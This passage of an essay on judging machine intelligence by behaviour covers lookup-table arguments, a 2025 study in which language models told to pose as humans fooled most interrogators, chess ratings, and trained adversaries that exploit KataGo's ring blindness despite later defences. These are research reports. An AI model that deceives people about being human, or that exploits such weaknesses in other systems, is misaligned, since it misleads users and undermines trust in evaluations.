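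Copeland, introducing Turing's paper, finds no evidence that Turing defined thinking as passing the game. Turing wrote of a "criterion" for thinking, and said in the 1952 discussion that he was not trying to define it. He also accepted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Such a machine would think and still fail the game, which could not happen if thinking meant passing it. On Copeland's reading, passing shows that a machine thinks, but failing does not show that it doesn't. In the same way, breathing unaided shows that somebody is alive, although a person can be alive without it.

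The text favours Copeland, and the difference affects what counts as an objection. A criterion only has to hold for machines that could actually exist, whereas a definition has to hold in every case anyone can coherently imagine.

### Replies from a list

The best-known objection is that a machine could pass by looking up its replies. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the computer scientist John McCarthy raised this objection in 1956, in their preface to *Automata Studies*, the collection that contains Moore's chapter. They imagined a machine with a stored response for every possible sequence of inputs. With suitable responses, it would satisfy Turing's definition as they understood it, yet few people would say that it was thinking. They suggested that a better definition would have to consider how a machine arrives at its replies, just as people distinguish someone who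 works out an answer from someone who has memorised it.

In the same volume, James Culbertson's chapter "Some Uneconomical Robots" described how to build such a thing out of idealised nerve cells. A robot with *n* sensory cells, each of which either fires or stays silent at every moment, can receive 2^(*nt*) different histories of stimulation in a lifetime of *t* moments. Culbertson's robot has, in outline, a separate internal cell for each history, which fires only when that history occurs and triggers whatever action the designer has chosen for it. The designer can therefore give the robot any behaviour. However, a robot with ten sensory cells and a lifetime of ten moments would already need about 10^30 internal cells.

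A lookup table of this kind is a finite-state machine with one state for each history. If it stores what a particular person would say after every possible conversation of up to an hour, no experiment of up to an hour can distinguish its words from that person's.

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) turned the objection into a general argument that behaviour alone cannot settle whether something is intelligent. Block first improved the definition he was attacking. Human judges can be fooled too easily, and they can reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like. He therefore removed the judge and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He wrote "capacity" because an intelligent being may be paralysed or may prefer to act stupid.

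He then described a machine that meets this definition. A large team of programmers lists every string of sentences that people could type within an hour, and keeps those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. To make the replies consistent, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it looks for strings that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

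Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can reply sensibly to anything. If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and put it on the list. He compares the machine to a man who seems brilliant because he plays two chess grandmasters at once, but who is copying each one's moves against the other. Block calls his position psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

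Under Block's psychologism, even Martians with mental machinery quite different from ours could be intelligent. His argument rules out only certain ways of producing replies, and he admits that he cannot say exactly what richness of processing his machine lacks.

### The size of the table

Suppose an interrogator types 300 words, each chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000² possibilities for the first two words and 10,000^300, or 10^1200, for all 300. The table needs a reply for each of these sequences. Physicists usually estimate that the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms.

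Most of those 10^1200 histories are gibberish, but removing the gibberish does not help much. Block considers an estimate that counts only sentences that make sense. With 10^15 such sentences of 20 words each, a conversation of 100 sentences gives 10^1500 possible strings. A smaller table would store one reply to each remark, so that only the interrogator's sentences multiply the possibilities. If the interrogator types 50 of the 100 sentences, there are still 10^750 conversations. An interrogator who suspects a table can also type gibberish on purpose, since a person could easily react to it.

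Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one coherent counterexample refutes such a claim even if nobody could build it. He adds that the machine may be physically possible anyway. If matter were infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, a small space there could hold any amount of information.

Copeland argues that this shows only that passing the game without thinking is possible in some imaginary world, but Turing needed the inference from passing to thinking to hold in the actual world. In the 1952 discussion, the mathematician Max Newman remarked that a machine could find the best move in chess by analysing every variation, if it were allowed thousands of millions of years. Turing replied that time was the real technical difficulty.

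### Shieber's limit on memorised conversation

Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle and asks what a pass would show in practice. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from theoretical computer science, in which a questioner who chooses questions unpredictably can become almost certain, though never logically certain, that the answerer has some ability. A table that covered only one in a million of the conversations an interrogator was equally likely to hold would pass about one test in a million. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the machine could also have handled most of the other possible conversations, and a table could do that only if it were enormous.

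The calculations for Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, estimate how long a table could last. The longest test it can pass, in seconds, is

*t* = log₂(*N*) / β

where *N* is the number of bits it can store and β is the number of bits of new conversation per second. Shieber allows five bits per word, which amounts to about 32 equally likely choices for each word, and 200 words per minute, so β is about 16.7. Each extra second then multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000. For storage he allows one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10^−35 metres across, which he regards as a gross overestimate.

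| Machine | Longest test | Words |
|---|---|---|
| As large as the universe | 36.6 seconds | 122 |
| Ten times that radius | 37.2 seconds | 124 |
| As large as possible if light must be able to cover its radius during the test | 27.1 seconds | 90 |
| One mile in radius | 23.1 seconds | 77 |
| One mile in radius, with a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds | 19 |

Making the universe ten times wider adds less than a second, because the time grows only with the logarithm of the storage. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber puts the limit at "no more than a few seconds". That limit fits only the last machine in the table, which uses a realistic storage density.

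Moore had to assume an upper limit on the machine's size, whereas Shieber bases his on physics. A tester who accepts Shieber's limit can learn, without looking inside the machine, that its replies do not all come from a list.

This does not refute Block's main claim, because physics cannot show that an imaginary machine is incoherent. Block had also already considered requiring the machine to avoid explosive growth in resources. He pointed out that this is a condition on internal processing, so anyone who adds it has accepted psychologism. I think Block and Shieber are both right, because they address different questions. Shieber can accept Block's point, since he claims only that the test gives evidence about whether the condition holds.

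Excluding lookup tables does not exclude every unintelligent machine. Block suggests a hybrid with a relatively small set of stored conversations and a bag of conversational tricks. He also imagines a computer that predicts somebody's replies by calculating the motion of every particle in their body. The computer's size need not grow explosively with the length of the conversation, and Block doubts that it would be intelligent, though many people would disagree. Shieber says that he has answered only the argument from memorisation and that another argument against the test might succeed.

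### PARRY and the psychiatrists

The tricks Block had in mind came from ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It imitates a psychotherapist by looking for key words. If the user types "My father is afraid of everybody", it asks what else comes to mind about the user's father, ignoring "everybody" because "father" ranks higher. If it finds no key word, it may return to something the user said earlier. It worked well in short conversations with people who were not trying to expose it.

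In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues tested PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoid delusions. Eight psychiatrists interviewed real patients and PARRY by teleprinter and rated how paranoid the replies were. The researchers then sent transcripts to other psychiatrists and asked which patient was the program. About 40 replied, and about half of them were right, roughly the result expected from guessing.

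The result is less impressive than it sounds. A paranoid patient may be evasive, hostile or stuck on one subject, so PARRY's failures to follow the conversation could pass for symptoms. The psychiatrists who chose the questions were assessing a patient rather than trying to detect a machine, and those who did try to detect one had only a transcript and could not ask questions.

### The three-party test of 2025

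Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave interrogators much more freedom. Each interrogator had two chat windows side by side, one connected to another participant and one to a program, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the human. Messages were limited to 300 characters. The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid volunteers for research. Each completed eight rounds, with roles assigned at random. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

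Three of the programs, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, were large language models, which generate text after training on vast amounts of writing. The fourth was a version of ELIZA, included to check that interrogators could recognise a weak imitation. The language models all received the rules, some recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang, usually writes fewer than five words and does not pretend to know much. The software delayed each message to imitate reading, thinking and typing.

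The table shows how often interrogators chose the program as the human.

| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) |
| LLaMa with persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) |
| LLaMa without persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) |
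| GPT-4o without persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) |

Jones and Bergen count a program as passing if interrogators choose it at a rate not significantly below 50%, the rate expected from guessing. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed in both groups when they had the persona. A weakness of this standard is that a program can pass more easily with fewer games. GPT-4.5 without the persona won only 42% of its 76 games with Prolific participants, which is not significantly below 50%, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 31%. This weakness does not affect the result for GPT-4.5 with the persona, which was significantly above 50% in both groups.

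Turing's prediction implies a lower threshold, since an interrogator who is right at most 70% of the time chooses the machine at least 30% of the time. Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met this threshold with the Prolific participants, but not with the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen did not run the separate set of games needed for Turing's original comparison with a man pretending to be a woman.

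### How instructions, time and judges change the result

The persona raised GPT-4.5's overall rate from 36% to 73%. Jones and Bergen call crediting the persona's writers rather than the model a distinction without a difference, since people also wrote ELIZA, and developers could train the same manner into a model. Block's distinction between a machine's own intelligence and its programmers' gives a better reason to credit the model. Aunt Bertha's programmers wrote out its replies in advance, while GPT-4.5's persona specifies only a style and a character.

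The effect of time is harder to isolate because tests of different lengths also differ in other ways. "Human or Not?", an online game of two-minute chats, attracted more than 1.5 million users in its first month. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) report in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* that players correctly judged whether their partner was human 68% of the time overall, and 60% of the time when the partner was a program. However, each player had only one partner, so players could not compare a program with a human. Jones and Bergen expect longer tests to be more demanding. Typing also limits how much people can say in five minutes. Eight short messages may contain fewer than the 90 words that Shieber's largest workable table could cover, though probably more than the 19 words possible with realistic storage.

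The 2026 experiment by Di Maio and colleagues was smaller and shorter than Jones and Bergen's, but it tested group conversation. The researchers put 17 people and 19 language models in chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time. Nobody knew how many humans were in the room, and afterwards everyone, including the models, had to say who was human. Participants still sometimes mistook models for people.

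The judges' methods matter at least as much as the time they have. In Jones and Bergen's study, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something strange or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions, but few did either. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. This also matters for Shieber's argument, because a pass is good evidence of a general ability only when the questions are hard to predict.

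Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy across the two groups. The undergraduates did better than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about local places and slang. A test of spoken conversation, *Human or Machine?* (2026), however, found that experience mattered more than demographics, and suggests that it may become harder for machines to pass as the public gets used to them.

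None of the systems in that test passed. Listeners judged even recordings of real people to be human at most 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. Synthetic voices reading scripts very similar to real conversations scored lower than the real recordings, which suggests that sound alone gave some of them away. Turing had excluded tone of voice for this reason, and passing in typed conversation does not show whether a system would pass in speech.

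Judges can also work from finished conversations. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs of dialogues from Jones and Bergen's experiment to test automated judges. Researchers can then compare many judges on the same evidence, but the judges, like the psychiatrists who read PARRY's transcripts, cannot follow up on a suspicious answer.

A program that passes Jones and Bergen's test can take a person's place in a short typed conversation without interrogators like theirs reliably noticing. They describe it as a test of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, and not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human, so a polite witness who excelled at mathematics might do badly.

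Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games. If its conversation had been indistinguishable from a person's, they would have chosen it about half the time. They could detect a difference, but usually misread it as a sign that the machine was the human. Reversing their verdicts would therefore have identified the machine in 73% of games.

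## Measuring chess and Go programs by their play, from 1950 to today

A Turing test depends on its judges, and many of Jones and Bergen's interrogators misread the evidence. Chess needs no such judges, because its rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. A tester can also find human opponents at every level from beginner to world champion.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) chose chess partly because its moves and goal are sharply defined and the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless. Another reason was that people generally think playing well requires thought, so a successful program would force them either to admit that thinking can be mechanised or to narrow what they mean by it. Shannon wanted a machine that played a reasonably good game, whereas Turing's 1948 experiment had used chess to see whether a player could recognise a machine.

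In theory, chess has right and wrong moves, because every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Usually, though, nobody can tell which of these results a position should have. Shannon estimated that following every line of play from the opening would mean examining about 10^120 games, and that a table of the best move in every position would need about 10^43 entries. Computers have since solved all positions with up to seven pieces, but most positions have more. Testers therefore mostly compare players with one another rather than with perfect play.

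### Can a machine outplay its designer?

Shannon noted that the designer of a chess program could in principle work out the program's move in any position, and so play equally well. But the calculation would take far too long, and given equal time to decide, the machine might well play the stronger game. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) adds that a designer frustrated by losing could easily weaken the program.

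In a 1952 article, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?", Ashby argued that a machine could surpass its designer in skill, not just speed. He was answering an old argument that a machine can contain no more skill than its maker puts in. Ashby replied that natural selection produces well-adapted animals without a skilled designer, and that a chess machine could work similarly by trying random variations and keeping the ones that won. The designer would only have to supply a source of variation and a way to recognise success.

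A match can show that a machine outplays its designer, but not whether its advantage comes from fast calculation or from selection. Shannon's program would have had only fast calculation, since it could not learn from its mistakes. Shannon thought a self-improving program was possible, but found the methods proposed by then impractical.

### Mac Hack VI and the Elo formula

The first program to earn a tournament rating was Mac Hack VI, which Richard Greenblatt began writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1965. It played by teletype. In February 1967, after entering the Massachusetts Amateur Championship, it was rated 1239. In four tournaments that year it won three games, drew three and lost twelve. Its first win was against Ben Landey, who was rated 1510.

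The US Chess Federation had adopted its rating system in 1960 from the physicist Arpad Elo. In the form most common today, the system predicts player A's average score against player B as

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the two ratings, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Players with equal ratings should each score 0.5. If A is 400 points ahead, the power of ten is 10^−1, so *E* is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Mac Hack was 271 points behind Landey, which gives it an expected score of 0.17, or about one point in every six games. Its win was therefore welcome but not astonishing.

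After each game, the system adjusts a player's rating by *K* × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is the actual score and *K* controls how fast ratings change. If *K* is 20, a player gains 1.8 points for beating somebody rated 400 points lower and drops 18.2 for losing to them.

A small number of games gives only a rough estimate of a program's strength. Mac Hack scored 4½ points from 18 games, or 25%, which by the formula puts it about 190 points below its average opponent. The standard error of that score, a measure of how far luck is likely to move it, is about 9 percentage points. Two standard errors either way give a range from 7% to 43%, so Mac Hack could have been anywhere from 50 to 450 points weaker than its opponents.

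Differences between modern programs are much smaller. A 10-point lead predicts a score of 0.5144. If there are no draws and the players are almost equal, the standard error after *n* games is 0.5/√*n*, so an advantage of 0.0144 equals two standard errors after about 4,800 games. Even then, a program that is 10 points stronger will show an advantage that large only about half the time. Draws make scores vary less, so if 60% of games are drawn, about 1,900 games are enough.

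The developers of the free chess program Stockfish report that version 18 gained up to 46 Elo points on version 17 in their tests. A 46-point lead corresponds to a score of about 57%. They also report that the new version won four times as many game pairs as it lost. In each pair, the programs play the same opening twice and swap colours, so neither benefits from an opening that favours one side.

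These calculations assume that each game provides new evidence, but a program that always makes the same move in the same position may play the same game repeatedly. Shannon saw that an opponent who found one winning line could beat such a program every time by repeating it, so he suggested that the program choose at random between moves of nearly equal value.

### What one rating hides

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. A rating means little outside the group of players it was earned against. In 1988 the program Deep Thought reached 2551 on the US scale against human opponents. In 2016 the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated the program Komodo at 3361, but on a list for machines only, so the difference between the two figures does not measure progress. A rating also measures skill at only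 one kind of game. To address this, researchers later tried scoring single programs on dozens of Atari games.

The formula also assumes that a single number can describe a player's strength. If A is rated 200 points above B, and B 200 above C, then A is 400 above C, and the formula predicts that A will score about 91% against C. No set of ratings can represent a group in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

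Suppose program A scores 75% against B, B scores 75% against C, and C scores 75% against A. If they all play each other equally often, each scores 50% overall and gets the same rating. The rating formula then wrongly predicts an even match for every pair. If the organiser makes A play B nine times as often as C, A's score and rating rise, the score to 70%, although A plays exactly as before.

Good players have long looked for weaknesses in particular machines. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, then a world champion, drew an eight-game match with the program Deep Fritz. He won two of the games by playing quietly for advantages too far ahead for its search to find. This approach depended on knowing what sort of opponent he had, which a rating does not measure.

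### Measuring the moves

In 1982, Ken Thompson published experiments on how search depth affects a chess program's strength. He and Joe Condon had built a chess machine called Belle at Bell Labs, and he had versions of it play one another with different limits on how many plies (moves by one player) they could search. Each extra ply added very roughly 200 rating points, with smaller gains at greater depths.

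The versions differed only in their search limit, so Thompson could attribute the difference in results to search depth. The gain may be smaller against other opponents, because a deeper version of Belle examines everything that a shallower version does and a little more, and both misjudge positions in the same ways.

In 1985 the computer scientist Monty Newborn used data from Belle on how often searching one ply deeper changed its choice of move. The extra ply changed the move in about a third of positions at shallow depths and less often at greater ones, and Newborn proposed that the gain in rating from each extra ply fell at a similar rate. Move changes can be counted without an opponent, but the count does not show whether the new moves are better.

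Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth went further in "Intrinsic Chess Ratings" (2011), which estimates a player's strength by comparing each move with the judgement of a stronger program. For every legal move, that program calculates δ, how much worse the move is than the best one, usually in units of a pawn. If the player chooses the best move with probability *p*₀, the model gives any other move the probability

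*p* = *p*₀^(*e*^((δ/*s*)^*c*))

The numbers *s* and *c* describe the player. A player with a low *s* notices small differences between moves, and a player with a high *c* rarely makes large mistakes.

In a position with two legal moves, one a tenth of a pawn worse than the other, a player with an *s* of 0.1 and a *c* of 1 has an exponent of *e*, or about 2.72. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so *p*₀, the probability of the better move, is about 67%. A more discerning player with an *s* of 0.05 and the same *c* has an exponent of *e*², or about 7.39, and finds the better move about 80% of the time. Regan and Haworth fitted the model to games by players with known ratings, so they could convert *s* and *c* into a rating on the same scale.

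Each game contributes dozens of decisions instead of one result, and the method can compare players from different decades who never met. But its accuracy is limited by the program that judges the moves. If a player judges a position better than that program does, the method will count some of the player's best moves as errors. It also penalises players for deliberately choosing a slightly inferior move that a particular opponent will find hard to answer.

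Regan has used similar models to look for cheating, by estimating how likely a player with a given rating is to match a computer's choices as closely as the suspected player did. If such a match would be very rare, that is evidence that something unusual happened, but investigators still have to find out how.

### Kasparov's inference from Deep Blue's moves

People were inferring hidden human help from chess moves long before 1997. Shannon mentions the Maelzel Automaton, a supposed chess machine with a strong player concealed inside it. In an essay about the Automaton, Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that a human was in control, partly because it sometimes lost and he thought a true machine would always win. Shannon points out that this does not follow, because a machine that wins every game is much harder to build than one that wins occasionally.

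In May 1997, the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. The argument over the match centres on the second game. Deep Blue exchanged a pair of pawns and moved a bishop to a dominating square, leaving Kasparov with few useful moves, when it could have attacked with its queen to try to win pawns. Kasparov thought this was a human decision, because the computers he knew would have taken the pawns. He also resigned in a position that analysts soon found he could probably have drawn. To Kasparov this made the earlier moves even more suspicious, since a machine that could play them should not have allowed the draw.

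He suggested that people might have intervened and asked IBM for the computer's logs. IBM refused at the time but later published them.

Both observations can be explained without a human helper. Shannon had explained in 1950 that programmers can change a program's style by altering a few numbers in its evaluation formula. High penalties for positional weaknesses, for example, make it a positional player. IBM's team had worked with grandmasters to improve Deep Blue's evaluation since Kasparov beat an earlier version in 1996, and the rules let them adjust it between games. Kasparov based his expectations largely on other programs and an older Deep Blue. The draw he missed depended on a long series of checks, so a search could easily have found the bishop move without reaching the end of that line.

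Unlike the moves, the logs show how the machine reached its choice. The search first favoured the queen attack, then switched when looking deeper lowered its value. IBM controlled the logs, so a determined sceptic could still say that somebody had altered them. Another test would have been to give the machine the same position and the same time, with no staff nearby. If it had chosen the same moves, there would have been no need to suppose that a human had helped. If it had chosen differently, the result would have been hard to interpret, because Deep Blue searched on many processors at once and small timing differences could change its choice. IBM retired the machine after the match.

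Kasparov's team may also have misread the first game. Deep Blue made a pointless rook move near the end, and the team looked for a deep reason, such as every other move leading to a forced loss many moves later. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, later told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had made the program pick a move at random. In his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, Kasparov wrote that he had come to believe IBM did not cheat.

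### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. They capture a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. Programs overtook people in 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 and Ke Jie 3–0. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, became the strongest program available to the public. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches possible continuations. It learned mainly by playing against itself, much as Ashby had imagined a machine might.

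In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They could feed any position to KataGo's network and read its outputs, but could not see its weights. They call this grey-box access, although it consists entirely of queries.

1. The adversary started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.
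2. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and its own network for its own moves.
3. It began with an early, weaker version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers gave it a later version or let KataGo search more.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against the strongest KataGo network of the time when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under the rules KataGo was configured to use, a game ends when both sides pass, and an area counts as territory only if it contains no enemy stones. The adversary left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's area. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, but KataGo passed without capturing them and got no points for that area.

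Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing when doing so could still affect the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. They repeated the training and obtained a second adversary, which plays in an entirely different way. It induces KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it loses the ring.

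The second adversary also beat the original KataGo, without the rule about passing. A visit in this table is one step of KataGo's search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search clearly helps, but the last figure comes from only 50 games and could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%.

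Training this adversary took more computation, about 14% of the amount used to train KataGo, but a person could then use the weakness it had found. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, with no computer assistance. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Others have used the same method against several more Go programs, including some whose code is not public.

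### How a superhuman record missed the weakness

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. It won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so a rating based only on those games would put it about 620 points above KataGo. A rating based on games against a few amateurs would put it near the bottom of the list.

KataGo earned its record against opponents who were trying to play well by ordinary standards. Strong players seldom aim for positions with large rings, so even a very long record contained little evidence of how KataGo handled them. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, apparently without anyone exploiting the weakness.

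Self-play training did not expose the problem either. In an idealised form, it leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but actual training covers only a tiny part of the game. If both copies of a program misjudge rings in the same way, neither learns to attack them. KataGo also shows that cycles such as the one above can occur at a very high level of skill, although there had been some reason to think they become rarer as players of games like Go improve.

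KataGo's developer suggested that the network might assess whether a group is safe by combining information from neighbouring points, a method that works for ordinary groups but fails on large rings. If so, the program could have an excellent record while using a rule that is wrong for a class of positions. Shannon's remedy of choosing randomly between similar moves would not help much, because an opponent who understands the weakness does not need to repeat a particular game.

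### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. This made the program almost immune to the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against a KataGo network from May 2023, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training an adversary against the latest KataGo. In the other, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, in case the usual design caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each program.

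| Defended program | New adversary's method | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Getting KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
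| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of games when the program had 4,096 visits, and no adversary matched the original 97% at high visits. But a defence that stopped every earlier adversary could still fail against a new one. The new adversary often took far less computing power to train than the program it beat, and the one in the fifth row took less than 5% as much. Human players find the various rings much the same and equally easy to answer.

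The transformer result makes the usual network design an unlikely cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining both designs reduced the existing cyclic adversary's average probability of success from 70% to 24%. Tseng and colleagues' experiments suggest that an adversary trained specifically against the new network could succeed considerably more often.

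### Where KataGo stands in 2026

The latest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers have since released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, an online service for analysing Go games, says these networks make its analysis significantly stronger and reduce misreadings in complicated fights. AI Sensei gives no results for ring attacks, and greater strength in ordinary games does not show whether the weakness remains.

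In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match, with a two-stone handicap in his favour in each game. The handicap was worth about 18 points and gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start, the Chinese news site Guancha reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). KataGo had nevertheless beaten other professionals overwhelmingly with the same handicap, and few people in the Go world had expected Shin to win the match.

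The time limits also favoured him. The Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News reports in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that Shin had five hours per game plus 30-second periods, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. The match measures how far ahead KataGo is under one set of conditions, and does not show that Shin could beat it on equal terms.

Shin won by ordinary good play, avoiding fights and protecting his early lead. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had beaten an earlier version of KataGo after giving it nine handicap stones, because he knew which mistake to look for.

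## Reconstructing a program from queries, from 1967 to today

A rating predicts how often a program will win, but not which move it will make. Computer scientists have also tried to recover a program's entire behaviour from queries, by building a machine that matches the program's output for every input. A tester could then study that machine for weaknesses like KataGo's instead of waiting for an opponent to find them.

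Moore showed in 1956 that no finite experiment can identify a machine of unknown size. In 1967 E. Mark Gold relaxed the requirement in "Language Identification in the Limit". His learner may revise its guess any number of times, as long as it eventually settles on a correct one.

### Learning without a deadline

In Gold's theory, a language is any set of strings, such as the inputs to which a program returns "yes". The learner knows which languages are possible, receives one piece of information at a time and guesses the language after each one. Gold's abstract, reprinted in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, calls a class of languages learnable if some algorithm can learn every language in it, meaning that after some finite time its guesses are all the same and correct.

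*Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021) illustrates this with a game about sets of whole numbers. The teacher reveals that 6 is in the set, and the learner guesses that the set contains only 6. When the teacher reveals 18, the learner guesses the multiples of 6, and when the teacher reveals 14, the learner guesses the even numbers. If that guess is right, no later number will contradict it. But the teacher never confirms it, so the learner cannot know whether a later number will refute it.

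Gold compared two sources of information. A text lists only strings that belong to the language, in any order, and eventually includes each of them. An informant goes through all strings and labels each as inside or outside the language.

A text is enough if the learner knows the language is finite. The learner can guess exactly the strings seen so far, and will be right once every string has appeared. Gold proved that adding a single infinite language to the class of finite languages makes it unlearnable. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains the proof, which applies to any learner. Suppose the possible sets are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all whole numbers.

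1. The teacher repeats 1 until the learner guesses {1}, then adds 2 and repeats both numbers until the learner guesses {1, 2}, and continues in this way.
2. If the learner at some point never makes the expected guess, the teacher never adds another number. The learner has then failed on a finite set, although it has seen every member.
3. If the learner makes every expected guess, the teacher eventually shows every whole number. The correct answer is then the infinite set, but the learner has changed its guess infinitely often.

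Any class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language includes a chain like this. The languages that finite-state machines can recognise form such a class, so a log of accepted inputs is not enough to guarantee that even these simple programs can be reconstructed.

Johnson points out that the theorem concerns classes of languages and that the complexity of each language is irrelevant, although several psychologists have read it as a claim that one complicated language can be unlearnable. If only one language is possible, a learner that always guesses it is right. Learnability depends on how the languages in the class overlap. For example, suppose each possible language is a set containing all the whole numbers except one. The learner can succeed by guessing that the missing number is the smallest it has not seen. If the set of all whole numbers is also possible,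 no learner can succeed, because any finite list of examples from that set also fits a smaller set in the class.

An informant removes this difficulty. The learner can list all finite-state machines in order of size and always guess the first that fits the data. Every machine listed before the first correct one gives a wrong answer for some string, and the informant will eventually present that string. A tester who can reset a black box and send it any string has an informant, and so can identify any finite-state machine in the limit without knowing how large it is. This is consistent with Moore's theorem because the tester never knows whether the current guess is correct.

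The search can also be very slow. Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest machine that fits a given set of examples is NP-hard, so it probably requires exponential time. In *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces*, Giantamidis and Tripakis (2016) avoid this problem by accepting a machine that may not be the smallest. Their best algorithm merges states that the record does not distinguish. It recovers the right machine if the record contains a "characteristic sample", which covers every state and transition and includes inputs that tell the states apart. A record that nobody designed may lack such a sample, but a tester who chooses the queries can make sure to collect one.

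### Angluin's L* algorithm

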